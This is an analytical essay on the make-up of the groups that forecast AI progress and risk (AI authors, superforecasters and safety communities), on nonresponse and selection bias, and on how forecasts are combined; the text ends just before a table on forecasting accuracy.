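For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues invited everyone they could reach who had published the year before at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the journal JMLR. About one in ten of these researchers was a woman. Among those who forecast the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and gave a region, 39% took their first degree in Asia, 31% in Europe, 26% in North America and 4% elsewhere. The median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years. Dreksler and colleagues' 2024 sample of AI researchers had a similar make-up.

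Nesta, a British innovation foundation, found in an older analysis that about 27% of AI papers from the United Kingdom had at least one female author. This is consistent with women being about 10% of authors, since a team of three authors drawn at random would then include at least one woman 27% of the time. Women made up 11.3% of the Google staff in Nesta's data who had published AI research. The University of Washington was the only institution in the data to reach 25%.

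The experts quoted in the news are a slightly different group. The Shorenstein Center reviewed more than 78,000 US news articles about AI and found that reporters cited men as experts 4.3 times as often as women. The imbalance is smaller than among AI authors, presumably because reporters also quote lawyers, economists and others who don't publish at AI conferences.

Superforecasters come from tournaments that people chose to enter. The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock helped run the US tournaments of 2011 to 2015 that identified the first superforecasters. More than four-fifths of the regular participants they studied were men, and about three-quarters were US citizens. The superforecasters came from this pool but may differ somewhat from it. Metaculus users are harder to describe because anyone can register under a pseudonym. The same problem affects open surveys such as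 the one by the AI Futures Project.

About two-thirds of respondents to the effective altruism movement's 2022 survey, run by the research group Rethink Priorities, were men, and about three-quarters were white. Reader surveys at LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI catastrophe, have found a larger majority of men. Among AI safety researchers, men outnumbered women by roughly nine to one in a 2024 survey by the software company AE Studio. All these figures are approximate because respondents volunteered and the surveys were run by the communities themselves or by closely connected groups.

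The specialists in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament overlapped with these communities. The organisers contacted research groups and university departments and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people applied, and the organisers chose 80 after reviewing their backgrounds.

| Speciality | Specialists chosen |
|---|---|
| AI | 32 |
| Long-run risks in general | 15 |
| Biological risks | 12 |
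| Nuclear risks | 12 |
| Climate | 9 |

About 42% of these specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the tournament's superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the specialists and 11% of the superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk. AI authors in general are far less involved, and only 10.3% of those in the 2023 survey said they had taken a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

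The tournament's forecasts roughly followed this involvement. Grace and colleagues report that the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 4.75% among the general risk specialists, 3% among the AI specialists, 2% among the nuclear and biological specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters. The ranking of the specialist groups is uncertain because each group was so small that their margins of error overlap heavily. The gap between the superforecasters and the general risk specialists is too large to be easily explained by chance.

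### How much people in the same community disagree

The median AI author put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher figures. The middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points. On the question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, Grace and colleagues found that one in ten respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 25% chance. On both questions, the medians for groups of authors defined by region, employer or seniority were within five percentage points of each other.

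AI authors are partly aware of this disagreement. When Grace and colleagues asked them how much their own forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) differed from a typical colleague's, 10% said a lot, 46% moderately and 44% only a little.

Opinions in the persuasion tournament varied even more. Excluding seven people who put the risk of extinction from AI at exactly zero, answers ranged from one in a million or less at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th.

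Leaders in AI safety seem to agree with each other much more, at least on dates. In February 2026, 59 participants in the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and related fields, shared forecasts, and half of their median dates for AGI fell between about 2032 and 2037. Among the AI authors surveyed in 2023, the middle half of the dates for machines taking over all tasks or occupations ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120.

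Part of this difference arises because AGI, as the summit's survey defined it, was an easier target than full automation. Two more years of evidence about AI could also have contributed. But a five-year range is very narrow for a question this uncertain, and people who read the same arguments and meet regularly tend to converge on similar dates whether or not the dates are right. Fifty-nine similar forecasts from such a group are therefore weaker evidence than the same forecasts from people who had never met.

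### Researchers who studied in Asia

AI authors differ most clearly by where they took their first degree. Those who took it in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. They also expected it significantly earlier than those who studied in North America in all three surveys (2016, 2022 and 2023), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Their views on risk are harder to summarise. Grace and colleagues asked respondents directly about extinction, and separately asked them to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from extremely good to extremely bad. The table gives the median answers for several groups.

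| Group of AI authors | HLMI extremely good | HLMI on balance bad | HLMI extremely bad | Extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in Asia | 15% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| First degree in North America | 10% | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| Work in industry | 12.75% | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| Work in academia | 10% | 15% | 5% | 5% |

Researchers who studied in Asia appear twice as worried as North Americans on the direct question but somewhat more optimistic on the other. Rounding may explain part of this. Most people answer such questions with round numbers, so the median tends to jump from 5% to 10% after a fairly small shift in opinion.

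Respondents also had to assume that HLMI would exist when they answered the five-outcome question, but not when they answered the direct questions about extinction. Someone who expects HLMI late, or doubts that it will come, might give a lower answer to a direct question, especially the version that covered only the next 100 years. This would fit the North American researchers, who gave later dates for HLMI. It would not explain why the Asian median was higher on the direct question than on the five-outcome question, so neither explanation is complete.

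Nobody has shown why region matters. People in Southeast Asia tend to be optimistic about AI, which suggests a cultural explanation, but researchers are not representative of their countries' populations. Many who earned their first degree in Asia now work elsewhere, and those who left may differ from those who stayed. The survey recorded where people studied as undergraduates, which is weak evidence of how long they lived there or what they later learned from colleagues.

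### Women in AI research

Among AI authors, women generally expected less extreme outcomes than men, both good and bad. Grace and colleagues report the direction of this difference but not its size. The pattern differs from that among the US public, where women are more pessimistic than men. Giving less probability to both catastrophe and a golden age does not make someone more pessimistic overall.

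Pew Research Center's 2025 report on AI experts found a familiar gender gap in optimism about AI. In late 2024, Pew surveyed just over 1,000 people in the United States who had written for or presented at AI conferences. Roughly six in ten of the men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with a little over a third of the women. Pew did not weight these answers to represent all AI experts, because nobody has a full list of them.

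In percentage points, this gap is more than twice as wide as the 11-point gap among the general public in Pew's 2026 poll, partly because optimism is far more common among experts, which leaves more room for a gap. In both groups, men were up to twice as likely as women to be optimistic.

If women in the general public were less hopeful about AI mainly because they knew less about it, the gender gap should shrink among people who publish AI research. It doesn't, just as the gap in views of nuclear technology doesn't shrink among physical scientists. Women and men with the same expertise can still have different experiences, though. Nine in ten of the colleagues of women in AI may be men, and this could affect how much these women trust the field to deliver benefits.

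The findings of Pew and of Grace and colleagues can both be true. Pew asked for an overall judgment of AI's effect, and a researcher who expects modest effects in either direction has less reason to call that effect positive than one who expects rapid human flourishing. But Pew's experts all lived in the United States, while most of the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed had studied outside North America, so the women in the two surveys may hold different views.

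### Seniority and employer

Established researchers' views were close to those of AI authors overall. Among all AI authors, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at least a 5% chance. The figure was 59% among those with at least 1,000 citations, 56% among those with at least 10,000, and 55% among those who had started their doctorates by 2003.

Years in the field made slightly more difference. The share was 54% among people who had spent at least five years in their current field, 51% after ten years and 48% after twenty. These groups overlap, because anyone with twenty years of experience also counts towards the other two. The overall average was 58%, so the share among newer researchers must have been higher, probably a little over 60%. Grace and colleagues fairly conclude that seniority had little effect, but a gap of 10 or more points between veterans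 and newcomers is not negligible. The veterans also include only people who stayed in their field. Some who came to see AI as dangerous may have left, and others may have changed speciality.

Neither time in the field nor citation count had a significant effect on forecast HLMI dates, but these comparisons used small samples. Although 1,714 people answered the HLMI question, each comparison included only a little over 200, split into four groups of 36 to 65. Forecasts vary so widely that groups of that size could easily hide a difference of several years.

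Industry staff and academics gave the same median probabilities for extinction and for extremely bad outcomes. Industry staff were slightly more hopeful, with a median of 30% for outcomes that are good on balance, compared with 25% among academics. Authors from the four venues new to the 2023 survey and those from the two original conferences predicted HLMI dates about three months apart.

### Who did not answer

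About 85% of the authors who received the invitation did not respond. To see how they differed from those who did, Grace and colleagues drew random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. They looked up each person's gender, region, employer, citations and the year they began a doctorate, and guessed where public information was unclear. The table shows how often members of four groups responded compared with the average. The last column multiplies these ratios by the overall response rate of 15%.

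| Group | Response relative to average | Approximate response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Industry staff | 61% | 9% |
| Women | 66% | 10% |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% | 10% |
| People in Asia | 84% | 13% |

The 2024 preprint describes the 61% and 66% as comparisons of each group's response rate with the average, while the published journal version describes them as comparisons of each group's share of respondents with its share of non-respondents. The difference matters little in practice, because about one woman in ten responded on either reading.

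A bigger weakness is the small number of women. If they were about a tenth of each sample, the check rests on only a few dozen women who responded and perhaps 60 who did not, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from under a half to about one. The finding that industry staff responded less often probably rests on more people. It also matters less to the answers about risk, since industry staff and academics gave the same medians.

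The check also covers only traits, not opinions, so it can show that women responded less often than men but not whether worried women responded more often than unworried ones. AI Impacts reports that about 15% of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything. They could see only its first three pages, and only the third mentioned human extinction. Researchers whose main work is AI safety were probably keener to take part, but they can't have been more than about a tenth of respondents, judging by the 10.3% with a particular interest in the subject. A very small, informal poll suggested that perhaps 10% of non-respondents had stayed away because of their opinions, a figure AI Impacts thinks is too high.

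In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked NeurIPS and ICML authors a similar question about the long-run effects of HLMI, and about 20% of those contacted took part. Their median probability for extremely bad outcomes was 2%, compared with 5% in the AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023. The year could explain some of the gap, but the AI Impacts median was the same before and after 2019. Two careful surveys of nearly the same population can probably differ by a few points because different people choose to respond. Most of the group differences in the 2023 survey are also only a few points.

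### Does thinking about AI risk make people worry?

AI researchers who had thought more about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave higher estimates of the danger. Grace and colleagues report that 71% of those who had thought about the subject a lot or a great deal put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought about it little or very little.

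These two percentages are hard to reconcile with the rest of the survey. The same article gives both groups a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%. The totals don't fit either. Of the 2,704 people who answered, 38%, or a little over 1,000, gave at least 10%. If the two percentages are right, the two groups account for about 1,000 of these people, leaving fewer than 30 among the other 970 or so respondents, most of whom had given the subject a moderate amount of thought. It is very unlikely that under 3% of this middle group gave 10% or more when the shares in the groups on either side were 34% and 71%.

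One of the published tables probably contains a mistake. The direct question about extinction gives a more reliable comparison. The median answer was 9% among those who had thought a lot about the subject and 5% among those who had thought little about it. There is still a gap, but it is much smaller than the figures of 71% and 34% suggest.

Learning could produce such a gap if researchers who study the arguments for AI catastrophe find them stronger than they expected and raise their estimates. Selection could also produce it, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that a single survey can't separate the two. The estimates of people who have thought longest may deserve extra weight if learning is responsible, but if selection is, they mostly reflect who was worried to begin with.

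Selection can also push the other way among AI authors as a whole. Someone who believes advanced AI will probably kill everyone has a reason not to build it, so AI authors may be less worried than the people who considered joining the field. The AI safety community draws on worried people who wanted to work on the problem. The two communities could therefore have different views from the start.

### A before-and-after survey at Harvard

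Asking people before and after they hear the arguments gives a better view of learning. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of this kind from a public talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of superhuman AI, and co-wrote the book under discussion, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes, drawing out his case and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

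About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both before and after the event. Half of these 89 worked outside academia, 15% were retired and four were undergraduates. The main question came from the survey of AI authors, with an added instruction to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven bands, from under 5% to above 95%, and the researchers used the midpoint of each band to calculate averages.

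The audience was already very worried when it arrived. Its median answer was in the band from 40% to 60%, while the median AI author had said 5%. The added instruction, the answer bands and more than two years of AI progress probably explain some of this difference, but much of it must come from who chose to attend. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024 and 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll.

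The average estimate rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it. The change depended strongly on how much people said they had already heard or read about the arguments.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
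| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers' answers suggest that hearing the arguments can raise people's estimates, at least in the short term. After the talk, nine of the 15 newcomers gave higher estimates and none gave lower ones, which would be surprising if estimates depended only on a worried temperament. The newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience.

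Learning explains the estimates people gave before the talk less well. Kestin and Soares found no significant link between those estimates and familiarity with AI risk, whereas the most familiar attendees should have given the highest estimates if reading about the subject steadily increased worry. After the talk, the least familiar people tended to give the highest estimates. The arguments may have most of their effect on first hearing, and people who know them well may have already changed their minds as much as they are going to.

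But even if people who know more about AI risk are more worried in the wider population, the choice to attend could have made newcomers and experts look alike on arrival. Someone who had heard little about AI risk and still spent an evening at a talk with that title was probably more worried than other newcomers, while an expert might have come out of professional interest or to disagree.

The experts' fall is too uncertain to interpret because it comes from two people out of ten, who each seem to have moved down by about one band. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models might absorb human values from the writing in their training data. But two changed answers are too few to show this, and the experts rated their own expertise.

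The design has other limits. Soares and Kestin analysed the effect of their own event, and although the survey was anonymous, some attendees may have felt that a higher answer was expected after an hour of argument. Respondents rated their familiarity only after the talk, which may have changed how much they thought they had known. The study had no comparison group that heard a talk on something else, and Soares and Kestin did not survey the audience again weeks later, when the effect might have faded. The specialists and superforecasters in the persuasion tournament still disagreed after four months, which suggests that people with settled views move much less than the Harvard newcomers did.

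Applying the newcomers' 12-point rise to AI authors is also risky, because AI authors mostly start near the bottom of the scale. A person in the middle of the Harvard scale who moves up one band gains about 20 points, while one who starts below 5% gains about 10. A similar effect could explain why authors who had thought a lot about the subject gave 9% and those who had thought little gave 5%, but so could a modest tendency for worried researchers to read more about it. The Harvard audience's starting estimates suggest that selection can be very strong when people choose whether to attend. It is probably weaker among AI authors, whom the survey team contacted because of their publications.

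## Does the skewed make-up of these groups bias their combined estimates?

A survey with too few women, or too few researchers trained in Asia, gives a biased average only if those people would have answered differently from everyone else. Among AI researchers the measured differences are mostly small, and correcting the make-up of the 2023 author survey moves its main forecast by about a year. Larger errors can arise if people's beliefs affect whether they respond, or if a whole community makes the same mistake. Neither problem would show up in a table of respondents' gender and region.

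### How much a group's share can move an average

Suppose a share p of respondents belong to group A, whose average answer is a, and the rest belong to group B, whose average answer is b. The overall average is p × a + (1 − p) × b. If an analyst changes group A's share to q and leaves the answers alone, the average becomes q × a + (1 − q) × b. Subtracting the first from the second gives:

shift in the average = (q − p) × (a − b)

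The combined estimate shifts by the change in a group's share multiplied by the gap between the groups, so the shift is small if either the change or the gap is small.

In the 2023 author survey, 624 (39%) of the 1,609 people who forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and gave a region had taken their first degree in Asia. Grace and colleagues estimated that people in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate. Dividing 39% by 0.84 puts their true share of AI authors at about 46%. Researchers who studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, so raising their share by 7 points makes the combined forecast about 0.8 years earlier, moving it from 2047 to 2046.

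The 84% is uncertain because it comes from samples of a few hundred people. If the true figure were 70%, the Asian share would be 55% and the date would move 1.8 years earlier. If it were 100%, no correction would be needed. The journal article also applies the 84% to people in Asia, while AI Impacts applies it to people who studied there, and many researchers who studied in Asia now work elsewhere. But no plausible correction is large. Even if every respondent had studied in Asia, the date would be less than 7 years earlier, and if none had, it would be about 4 years later.

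These figures are approximations, because the survey team averaged probability curves rather than dates, and the formula is exact only for the probability in a single year. Around 2047 the combined curve rises by roughly one percentage point a year, and the correction lifts the chance of HLMI by 2047 from 50% to about 51%. The date at which the chance reaches 50% therefore moves earlier by a little under a year, which agrees with the simpler calculation.

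Women responded at about 66% of the average rate, so the same correction raises their share from about 10% to about 15%. This moves an average by one-twentieth of the gap between women and men. That gap is unpublished, but if women's average estimate of extinction risk were 5 points below men's, the correction would lower the overall average by a quarter of a point. Raising women's share to 50% would move the average by 0.4 times the gap, or 2 points in this example. The effect is larger when the gap is wide. In Pew's survey of US AI experts, men were about 25 points more likely than women to expect AI to benefit the country, so the share expecting a benefit would have been about 10 points lower in a group that was half women than in one that was 10% women.

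Weighting women to 15% of the sample makes it match the people who publish AI research. Weighting them to 50% estimates the views of a hypothetical field with as many women as men, assuming the additional women would think like the few who are there now. They might not, since the women who entered a field that was nine-tenths male may be unusual.

The formula doesn't apply directly to the well-known 5% estimate of extinction risk, which is a median, but it does apply to the share of respondents who gave a probability of 10% or more. That share was 47% on the main version of the question, and it would have to pass 50% for the median to reach 10%. Adding 7 points to the Asian share would achieve this only if researchers who studied in Asia were about 40 points more likely than the rest to answer 10% or more (roughly 71% against 31%). Their median was higher, at 10% against 5%, but a much smaller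 difference could produce that. The correction points towards higher risk and earlier dates, whereas critics of the survey usually suspect a bias in the other direction, as AI Impacts notes.

### The analyst's choices matter more

Analysts also decide how much weight to give each question and how to combine the answers, and these decisions moved the 2023 forecast by decades. The table shows the published results for the two main questions, as Adamczewski recalculated them, and his preferred combination.

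| Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks question (HLMI), average curve | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations question, average curve | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions with equal weight, median curve | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The original article puts the even-odds date for occupations at 2116, six years later than the recalculation.)

Of the answers to the two questions, 31% were about occupations, because the survey team asked fewer people that question. Adamczewski resampled those answers so that they counted for half. The two-group formula also works for questions instead of groups of people. The dates for the two questions were about 69 years apart, so raising the share of occupation answers from 31% to 50% moves the average by about 13 years. This is about 16 times the correction for researchers who studied in Asia.

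Adamczewski gave the questions equal weight because he saw them as two wordings of one question. He also worried about how people quote the results. Of the 20 articles he checked that cited the survey, seven gave a date for at least one of the two events. Six of those gave only the earlier date, for tasks, and the seventh gave both.

The case against averaging the two answers is that the questions came with different instructions, and an average of inconsistent answers does not show which is closer to what researchers believe. Adamczewski had only moderate confidence in this step. A LessWrong post, *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, was bolder and included an offer to bet against people who expect advanced AI much sooner than the median expert does. But the 2073 estimate summarises answers from 2023, and experts' expectations have changed since then.

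Adamczewski had very low confidence that a median curve is better than an average one. He chose the median mainly because it gives the same result whether one combines people's probabilities or their dates. Both methods have weaknesses. The average, for example, barely changes when a low forecast becomes even lower. Averaging 1% with 10% gives 5.5%, and averaging 0.1% with 10% gives 5.05%, even though 0.1% is a tenth of 1%.

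A small error in the make-up of a sample can change the median a great deal when opinion is polarised. On the occupations question, many respondents gave full automation by 2100 almost no chance and many others thought it nearly certain. Suppose 51% of a group answer 5% and 49% answer 95%. The median is 5%. If the shares swap, the median jumps to 95%, while the average rises only from 49% to 51%.

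Averaging curves also makes the combined forecast too spread out, according to *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019), a review of how researchers combine expert forecasts. This happens even if each forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. The extra spread may explain part of the very long tail in the first two rows of the table. Adamczewski found that the median curve was always more concentrated than the average.

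He most strongly recommended showing how widely researchers disagree. The middle half of answers on the chance of full automation by 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%.

### When belief decides who answers

Reweighting fails when the belief the survey measures also affects who responds.

Suppose a survey invites 1,300 researchers, and 400 of them (31%) give AI-caused extinction a probability of 10% or more. These 400 are more interested in the subject, so 15% of them respond, compared with 10% of the others. The survey gets 60 responses from worried researchers and 90 from the rest, so 40% of respondents are worried. To recover the true figure, an analyst would have to divide the observed odds of 40 to 60 by 1.5, the ratio of the two response rates. But the analyst can't calculate that ratio without knowing what the nonrespondents believe.

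Reweighting by gender or region does not correct for worried people being more likely to respond. If about 31% of each sex is worried, and worried men and women are both 1.5 times as likely to respond as others of their sex, the survey estimate is 40% for each sex, and any weighting of the two still gives 40%.

In the 2023 survey, 47% of respondents gave extinction or something similar a probability of 10% or more. If those people were 1.5 times as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share would be 37%. A smaller bias could push the median probability of extremely bad outcomes below 5%. About 58% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 5% chance, but the true share would be below half if those people were 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else. With an overall response rate of 15%, this requires only that about 17% of them responded, compared with 13% of everyone else.

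Eager safety researchers can't account for the median by themselves, according to a rough calculation from AI Impacts' own figures. Even if the 10.3% of respondents with a particular interest in the subject all gave at least 5%, and an analyst excluded them all, 53% of the remaining respondents would have given at least 5%.

The other calculation concerns sceptics who stayed away. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts asked people who had declined to take part for their reasons, and 12 gave them. Two declined for reasons connected with their opinions, one because they didn't want the results to feed calls to slow AI down, and the other because they thought long-term risks drew attention away from systemic problems. If a tenth of non-respondents declined for such reasons and all of them would have answered below 5%, while the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the true share giving at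 least 5% would again be about 53%. Combining the two worst cases lowers the share to between 48% and 49%, just enough to move the median below 5%. AI Impacts considers a tenth too high, and a median slightly under 5% would not change the picture much.

These calculations cover only people with a strong motive. A weak tendency spread across everyone could bias the estimates as much and would be hard to detect. AI Impacts concedes that someone who writes "don't have time" might have found the time if they had been more concerned. In 2022 it also sent invitations under different institutional names and logos, including some linked to AI safety, and response rates hardly changed. That is mildly reassuring, but the same response rate could come from a different mix of people, and the test was not a careful experiment.

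This bias may affect forecast dates more than estimates of risk. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress, which probably appeals most to people who expect a lot of progress. AI Impacts suggests paying some invited researchers far more than $50, which should attract people who don't care about the subject. If their answers matched those of people who replied for less, the bias would probably be small.

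### Why averaging removes some errors and keeps others

In 1907, according to McAndrew and colleagues, Francis Galton showed that the plain average of a crowd's guesses was more accurate than individual guesses. An exact identity explains why:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − spread of the forecasts

In the economist Scott Page's diversity prediction theorem, the spread is the average squared distance between each forecast and the group's average.

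Suppose three people forecast the year of some breakthrough, and it happens in 2040.

| | Forecast | Error, in years | Squared error | Distance from the average | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2030 | −10 | 100 | −15 | 225 |
| Ben | 2045 | +5 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Chloe | 2060 | +20 | 400 | +15 | 225 |
| Average | 2045 | +5 | 175 | 0 | 150 |

The average squared error is 175 and the spread is 150. The difference, 25, is the square of the group's 5-year error. This relationship always holds because each person's error is their distance from the group's average plus the error of that average. When we square these sums and average them, the cross terms cancel because distances from an average add up to zero.

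The squared error of the group's average is therefore never larger than the average squared error of its members, and it is smaller whenever they disagree. Averaging cancels errors that differ between people, but it keeps the error they share. If all three forecasts had been ten years later, at 2040, 2055 and 2070, the spread would still be 150, but the average squared error would be 375 and the group would be wrong by 15 years.

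A larger sample doesn't reduce error that all the forecasters share. If 1,714 researchers made independent errors of about 30 years each, their average would typically be wrong by less than a year, but a ten-year error common to all of them would remain in the average. McAndrew and colleagues list correlated experts as one of the main unsolved problems in combining forecasts. When a fifth of the variance in people's errors is common to everyone, the average of any number of forecasters is no more accurate than the average of five independent ones.

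Forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard test of programming skill, show that a panel from varied professions can still share an error. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of problems soon after the survey closed. The problems change over time, so later scores may be lower. Still, at least half of the experts forecast too low a score for 2026, although the panel included economists and policy specialists as well as computer scientists.

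Disagreement does not by itself make a group more accurate, because a wild guess raises both terms of the identity, the average individual error and the spread. If Chloe had said 2090, the spread would rise from 150 to 650, and the group's error would triple to 15 years. A new member helps most when they are about as accurate as the others but wrong in a different direction.

Demographic variety seems to add little useful disagreement among AI researchers. The 11-year gap between the forecasts of those who studied in Asia and the rest contributes about 29 squared years to the variance of the forecasts (0.39 × 0.61 × 11²). The total variance is probably several hundred, because the middle 70% of researchers asked for dates put a 50% chance of HLMI anywhere from 7 to 50 years away. Nearly all of the disagreement is therefore between people from the same region.

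Analysts could instead weight people by their past accuracy. McAndrew and colleagues describe one such scheme, Cooke's method, which scores each expert's forecasts against known results and can give poor performers no weight. More elaborate schemes have generally done only slightly better than the plain average.

### Does diversity beat ability?

People who want more varied expert groups often cite a stronger claim by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, who argued in 2004 that a team of randomly chosen problem solvers can beat a team of the best individual ones. In their computer model, each solver searches a ring of numbered points for the highest value. A solver has three step sizes, tries each in turn, moves whenever a step leads to a higher value, and stops when none does. A team works in relay, with each member continuing from where the last one stopped, until nobody can find a higher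 value.

Teams of randomly chosen solvers did slightly better on average than teams of the best individuals. The best solvers tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck at the same points, while a random team usually had someone who could move on. Hong and Page also proved that, under certain conditions, the random team almost always wins.

In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions. Hong and Page assume that every solver sometimes gets stuck, and that whenever one gets stuck short of the best answer, another can find a better one. When the pool of candidates is large enough, the team of the best consists of copies of a single solver. The theorem then compares one solver who can get stuck with a group that can't, so its result is unsurprising. Thompson also argued that the computer experiment shows the value of randomness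 in a search and gives no evidence about diversity among people.

The philosopher Daniel Singer defended part of the original claim in 2019, arguing that the random teams do succeed in the model because of their diversity. The same year, Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues showed that the result depends on the problem. Hong and Page had assigned the values around the ring at random, so skill on one problem carried over poorly to the next. When the problems were less random, the diverse teams' advantage shrank and could reverse.

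The model also fits forecasting poorly. A team searching the ring can see at once whether a new point is better, but nobody can check today whether 2047 is a better date for HLMI than 2073. Diversity in the model means using different methods, and a man and a woman who read the same papers and extend the same trend lines may not differ in that way. Recruiting from other fields is more promising for questions where fields reason differently. Economists and AI specialists agree fairly closely on the pace of AI progress but not on economic growth, so mixing them should help more with forecasts of growth.

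### Accuracy and representation

Representation matters differently for forecasts than for other questions. The year in which machines can do every job better and more cheaply than people doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of it. The best forecast is the one that comes closest, even if the forecasters were all men from the same university. Representation therefore matters only when it brings in missing information or offsets a shared error.

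How much risk is acceptable is a separate question from how likely a catastrophe is. Two people can agree that advanced AI has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe but disagree about whether the possible cures and wealth justify taking that chance, and no later event will show that one of them was right. Because everyone would bear the risk, researchers' expertise gives their preferences no extra weight. A group that is 10% female is therefore the wrong group to ask how much risk is acceptable, even if its forecasts are excellent.

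In the 2023 survey's one question of this type, Grace and colleagues asked which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make researchers most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. In the American polls of 2026, about six in ten adults said AI was advancing too quickly. The wording and year differ, but researchers and the public may well have different preferences too. The formula suggests that the small number of women among the researchers explains little of the gap, and that being an AI researcher probably matters more than being a man. In Pew's poll, 68% of women and 58% of men thought AI was moving too fast, so a sample of the public that was 10% female would have given 59% instead of the 63% from a balanced sample.

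Many survey questions mix forecasts with values. Someone who says AI's risks outweigh its benefits is estimating both and deciding how much each one counts. The question about "extremely bad" outcomes also leaves respondents to decide what is extremely bad. AI Impacts says it isn't clear which outcomes respondents had in mind, and some of their written comments mentioned disasters other than extinction. An analyst can't tell from such answers whether a gap between groups is a disagreement about facts. For instance, women's support for AI at work fell faster than men's as job gains became less certain. Better forecasts would have changed women's minds only if they doubted the odds, since simply disliking the gamble more isn't an error.

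### Do narrow communities overlook harms?

Some critics think the make-up of these communities affects which dangers they study. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that the most influential approach to existential risk relies on a moral outlook that most people don't share. They wanted the field to become more diverse and its policy recommendations more democratic. On this view, a survey can report answers accurately and still be biased in its choice of questions.

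Critics can point to *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In two sets of photographs that researchers commonly used for such tests, about 80% and 86% of the people were lighter-skinned. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy on those photographs could have missed the problem. Buolamwini, who is Black, had noticed that face-detection software failed on her own face.

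People who defend the existing surveys reply that an argument about AI risk is no weaker for being made mostly by men. They can also point out that AI researchers don't ignore everyday harms. The 2023 survey asked about eleven worrying scenarios, including biased systems that worsen injustice, and for each one, more than 30% of respondents thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Only 115 of the 1,345 people who answered added a scenario of their own. When Grace and colleagues added work on AI bias to their examples of safety research, support for giving such research higher priority stayed at about 70%. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, researchers shared the British public's three leading worries.

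The defenders also worry that adding members for the sake of balance could make forecasts worse if the newcomers knew less. That is reasonable for questions about dates and probabilities, but it applies much less to choosing which questions to ask, where a newcomer only needs to know of a harm that the others have missed.

The defenders seem right that researchers would recognise most kinds of harm on a list. But *Gender Shades* concerned a familiar kind of harm, and the developers had missed how badly it affected one group. Answers to a question about "bias in AI systems" can't reveal that, however representative the respondents are, so a wider mix of people probably helps more in designing tests and questions than in averaging the answers. Surveys of researchers may also include too few of the critics. The person who told AI Impacts that long-term risks crowd out systemic problems gave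 this as a reason for not taking part.

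## Which groups have forecast AI progress more accurately?

So far, no group of specialists or practised forecasters has a clearly better record of forecasting AI. If one did, its answers would deserve extra weight whatever its make-up. Specialists and superforecasters have scored about the same on questions with known answers, and volunteers with short timelines have scored about the same as those with long ones. Most of them underestimated how fast AI would improve, and their shared errors are generally larger than the differences between them.

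### The 2022 tournament

The best comparison comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where specialists and superforecasters answered the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute released the first accuracy results in September 2025, covering the 38 of 172 questions that had been settled by then (*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*).

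Four of those questions concerned AI's performance on difficult tests. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened.

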